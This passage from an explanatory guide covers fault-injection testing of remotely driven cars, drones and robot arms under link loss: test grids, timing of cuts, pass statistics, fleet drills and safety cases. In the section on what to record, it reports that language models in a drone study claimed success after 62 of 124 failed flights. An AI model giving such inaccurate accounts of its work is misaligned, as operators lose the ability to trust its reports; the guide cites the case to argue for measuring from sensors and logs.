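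Each test also needs an expected result. VALU3S, a European research project, published test cases for a remotely driven vehicle, including these:

| Injected fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Commands arrive less than 150 ms late | The driver can still operate the vehicle |
| Commands arrive 150 ms late | The vehicle makes a safety stop |
| No heartbeat for more than 500 ms, no commands and no video | The connection closes |
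| Heartbeats and commands arrive, but no video | The connection stays open |

These are good tests because anyone can tell whether the system passed. But the last two check only the connection, so another test should check that the vehicle slows or stops when its driver loses the video.

A system can also pass with a badly chosen threshold. In *Evaluating the Safety Impact of Network Disturbances for Remote Driving*, Trivedi and Warg (2023) had people drive a simulated car while NetEm disturbed the connection. Some crashed when the delay was 50 milliseconds and 5% of data packets were lost. The set-ups differ, but 50 milliseconds is well within the range in which the VALU3S vehicle should keep driving.

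Fault injection can also find errors in the timing of a fallback. In *Simulation-based Evaluation of a Remotely Operated Road Vehicle under Transmission Delays*, Malik, Aramrattana and colleagues (2023) tested control software from the company Roboauto. The software should slow or stop a vehicle when delays exceed set limits. It behaved correctly in the vast majority of simulated failures, but reacted too early or too late in a few.

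### Choosing the moment of the cut

A car waiting at a red light can lose its link without much consequence, but the same failure three seconds later might leave it in front of oncoming traffic. Testers therefore need a grid that combines each kind of link failure with each important state of the machine. This one uses three machines as examples:

| Link failure | Car turning across traffic | Robot carrying a load | Drone with a low battery |
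|---|---|---|---|
| Total silence | Clears the oncoming lane or stops before it | Holds the load securely, then sets it down | Skips the usual wait and lands within reach |
| Delay rises to one second | Rejects late steering commands | Slows down before its instructions expire | Turns back earlier |
| Machine can receive but not send | Treats its remote driver as blind | Does not repeat a pick-up it has already done | Does not wait for permission to land |
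| Link drops every few seconds | Does not stop and start in the lane | Keeps the same grip | Does not restart its countdown each time |

Each cell needs several link cuts, at the beginning, middle and end of the turn. A car moving at 5 metres per second crosses a 7-metre carriageway in 1.4 seconds. A cut at a random moment in a ten-minute drive will almost never fall within that interval, so the test software should trigger the cut when the car reaches a chosen position.

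*Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) compared faults triggered in hazardous situations with faults triggered at random times. In 5,640 experiments, the researchers put wrong values into a driving program, but the same method works for link failures. Simulating 30 seconds of driving took about 35 seconds, so 5,640 half-minute runs would take only about 55 hours on one PC.

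### When stopping causes the crash

The grid should include what is behind the machine. Many remote-driving systems brake to a standstill as soon as the link fails. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (Brettin, Braun and colleagues, 2025) simulated what happens when a human driver is following. The simulations started from about 186,000 scenes of recorded traffic on a straight city street and cut the leading car's link in each. The ranges below come from using two models of how the following driver brakes.

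| Follower's reaction time | Collisions with firm braking (3.41 m/s²) | Collisions with half that braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

American highway officials use 2.5 seconds as a reaction time, though many alert drivers are faster. Braking more gently helps a lot at the shorter reaction times. But the car then needs about 57 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 28, with nobody steering, and the simulation did not include anything in front of it. The percentages also leave out how often links fail and how often someone is following closely, so they are not crash rates for real traffic. They are still good evidence that immediate braking needs testing before anyone calls it safe.

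### Tests on drones and robot arms

A partly working link can be worse than none. *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) describes tests in which small drones were jammed from 2 metres away while they sat on the ground, hovered and turned on the spot. The turning test checks whether a drone keeps following its last command after it loses control. One drone still received a few of its pilot's inputs while hovering. It got stuck climbing, veered left and then right, hit a wall and broke apart. A test that only cut the link completely would probably have missed this failure.

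The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel, 2025) reports results for six drone models, three of which could not return home automatically. One of those three stayed connected out to 600 metres, so it could be that far away when its link failed. The three that could return landed within 2 metres of home using GPS, but one of them missed by 41 metres when it navigated with its cameras instead, which could put it on a road.

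In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) tested the loss of a remote commander. A program on the ground started a simulated 37.8-minute flight and lost its connection for 4 minutes, but the drone completed the mission because a separate ground server held the plan. This resembles losing a remote model, but it does not test the loss of the radio link between the server and the drone. The researchers' procedure was to test their real drones' radio-loss fallbacks before flying, but the recorded results do not include those tests.

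Tests of cloud-run robot arms have mostly used delays or missing images. In the trial with the toy bear, Peng and colleagues also added a delay of 400 milliseconds. CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts whether or not someone moved the target, while VLASH succeeded in 6 with a fixed target and 3 with a moving one. The 400 milliseconds were on top of the system's ordinary delay, so even a result at "0 milliseconds" includes some delay. Test reports should give the total delay, because that is what affects the robot.

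*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* reports that the ordinary policy's successes fell from 14 of 30 trials to 2 of 30 when camera images were sometimes missing. The arm also made abrupt jumps. A count of completed tasks would not include these jumps, though they would matter more than the task to a person standing beside the arm.

### What to record

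Five measures cover most of what a designer needs to know:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Frequency of timeouts | Per hour of operation, separately for each place and network |
| Needless fallbacks | Fallbacks in which the link returned while the machine could still have waited safely |
| Time to a minimal risk condition | From the actual cut, including the time to detect it |
| Time spent blocking others | Total minutes in a lane, doorway or corridor, even if the machine later moves on by itself |
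| Successful resumption | Share of machines that return to work without repeating or skipping a step |

A longer timeout reduces needless fallbacks but delays necessary ones, so the designer needs to consider both effects together. Zhong and colleagues likewise want the frequency of fallbacks reported beside the collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful.

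An average can hide the worst cases, so a test report should list the slowest few separately. If 99 robots park in 10 seconds and one blocks a fire door for an hour, the average time is about 46 seconds.

Bychkov distinguishes the time a system takes to get back above its minimum acceptable quality from the time it takes to return to normal. A robot with a good on-board model may never fall below the minimum, yet work slowly for ten minutes after the link returns. He also measures how far quality drops, because two robots that recover equally fast may do very different amounts of damage before they do.

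Measurements should come from sensors and logs, never from the AI model's own account. In Ramos Silva and Burke's study, language models reported success after 62 of 124 failed flights. In some cases the server had replied "success" when it accepted a movement command, before the drone had moved. The logs also have to be kept on board, because a remote record would stop when the test cuts the connection.

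### What 300 successful cuts prove

Suppose a fallback fails with probability p each time the link is cut. If the cuts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cuts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A fallback that fails in 1% of cuts has about a 5% chance of passing 300 cuts in a row. A higher failure rate makes this less likely, so after 300 cuts without a failure, engineers put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. For any other large number n of cuts without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

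An upper bound of 1% on the failure rate may not be good enough. If 1,000 robots each lose their link once a day, a 1% failure rate means ten failed fallbacks a day. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, the company would need to cut the link about 30,000 times without a failed fallback. At two minutes each, those tests would take 1,000 hours on a test site.

One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. If engineers fix the fault and repeat only the failed test, they can't count 300 passes, because the other 299 came from the old software and the fix could have broken something else. Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that they repeated some failed trials, which could raise the pass rates but not lower them. When they repeated 17 trials that had already passed, 3 failed.

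The 300 cuts also have to match the way the machine will be used. Suppose a car's fallback always fails when the car is turning across traffic but works the rest of the time. If the car spends 1% of its time turning across traffic, 300 cuts at random moments have a 5% chance of missing the problem. Spreading the cuts evenly over the 12 cells of the grid would find it at once. But if the fallback passed every test, each cell would have only 25 passes, which gives an upper bound of about 11% on the failure rate in that cell. A tester needs cuts at random moments to estimate the overall failure rate, and many more cuts in the cells where a failure could kill someone.

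### When the cuts are not independent

Three hundred cuts in the same corridor on the same afternoon are not 300 separate pieces of evidence. If the floor is dry, the brakes will work every time, and the tester learns nothing about a wet floor. A rough correction for repeated tests at the same site is

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of cuts at each site and ρ is the correlation between results at the same site. With 30 cuts at each of ten sites and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cuts are worth about 19 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1% to about 14%.

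Large simulations can have this problem too. In the rear-end study, even a follower who reacted instantly collided in 63 of the starting scenes, but all 63 involved the same pair of vehicles. Brettin and colleagues warn that successive scenes from one pair are correlated, so the 186,000 scenes contain much less information than their number suggests.

Real outages also affect many robots at once, so the robots' results are correlated. If a server crashes and 200 robots park safely, the company has tested the brakes 200 times but a server crash only once. The next crash may happen during a software update, when every robot restarts together. The robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan each involved many cars, but statistically they were two events.

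### Testing a whole fleet at once

Some failures appear only when many machines lose contact together. One robot can find a free alcove, but 50 may queue for the same one and block the corridor. Reconnecting all at once can also cause failures. If 1,000 robots try to log in during the same second and the server can handle 50 logins a second, most will fail and try again. If each robot instead waited a random time of up to a minute, the server would receive about 17 logins a second, well within its capacity.

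Web companies already practise for such failures. Chaos engineering, which grew out of Netflix's tools for deliberately injecting failures into its production systems, tests whether a service can withstand realistic faults, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) explains. But a failed test at Netflix interrupts a film, while a failed test on a robotaxi fleet could block an ambulance. A robotaxi company should therefore work up to a live drill in stages:

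1. Simulate the whole fleet, using recorded positions from a busy day.
2. Cut off 20 cars together on a closed site.
3. Cut off a few empty cars on quiet streets at night, with staff nearby.
4. Gradually add more cars, and include the staff who answer requests and the city's emergency dispatchers.

Staff need a second link to the cars so that they can end the drill. The cars' software must not be able to use this link for anything else, or the drill won't test how the cars behave when they are cut off. The company should also decide beforehand what would end the drill, such as any car blocking a lane for more than a minute.

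A drill that only cuts the network would have missed the staff overload in San Francisco, so another drill should leave the network on and withhold most of the remote staff's answers. It is worth including real dispatchers, because people may overlook an alert or wait on hold in ways that nobody thought to program. The FAA used working controllers in its simulations for the same reason.

Even a company that runs one drill a month has only 12 results after a year. If all 12 drills succeed, the chance that the next one fails could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. Drills are therefore useful for finding faults, but they give a poor estimate of how often faults occur.

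### Making the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides one broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. For a hospital robot that can lose its link, the smaller claims might be:

- The robot detects the loss within its time limit in every state it is allowed to enter.
- From each of those states, it can reach a stable state using only what is on board.
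- It can stay there without harming anyone until staff arrive.
- It resumes only with current instructions and the right permission.
- The hospital can still move patients if every robot stops at once.

Claims about fallback behaviour should not depend on a reliable network. Even if the link works 99.99% of the time, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day will be disconnected for a total of one hour a day. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, argue that a company should allow remote operation only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Their example is a driverless car that calls a remote driver because it cannot handle a construction site. If the link fails while the car is among the workers, the remote driver cannot stop it safely, and the car's own software was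 not designed for the site. The car should not enter unless a separate on-board system can bring it to a safe stop there.

This is a better basis for a safety case because the company can test its own car but cannot control a mobile network. But this approach will also rule out some of the places where remote help is most useful.

Regulators leave much of the detail to companies. The UK Law Commission recommended that a remote-driving operator's safety case cover loss of the connection. It noted that a car stopping in its lane might be hit from behind, but left the operator to show that the design is safe enough. The German regulation on remote driving requires a system, separate from automatic emergency braking, for reaching a minimal risk condition, but doesn't specify what that system must be able to do.

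Different kinds of evidence support different claims:

| Evidence | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | What happens in thousands of cuts, including ones too dangerous to stage | Whether real brakes, radios and people behave as modelled |
| Site trials | Real detection times, stopping distances and balance | Rare situations, or a whole city's traffic |
| Incident records | How often links fail in service, and combinations nobody foresaw | Situations that have not happened yet, or that nobody reported |

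A company often has to combine them. Suppose its remotely driven cars lose their links once every 100 hours, another car is close behind 20% of the time, and 8% of sudden stops in that situation cause a collision. The expected rate is

0.01 × 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.00016 collisions per hour

or one every 6,250 hours. A fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day would have about one a week. The first number should come from service records, the second from recordings of traffic and the third from a simulation that the company has checked against real braking tests. If the records cover only a mild summer, or the simulated drivers react too quickly, the result will be too low.

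*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that results for one robot, task or configuration may no longer hold after a material change. If an update changes how a car brakes, the company should repeat every test in the grid that involves braking before it installs the update across the fleet.
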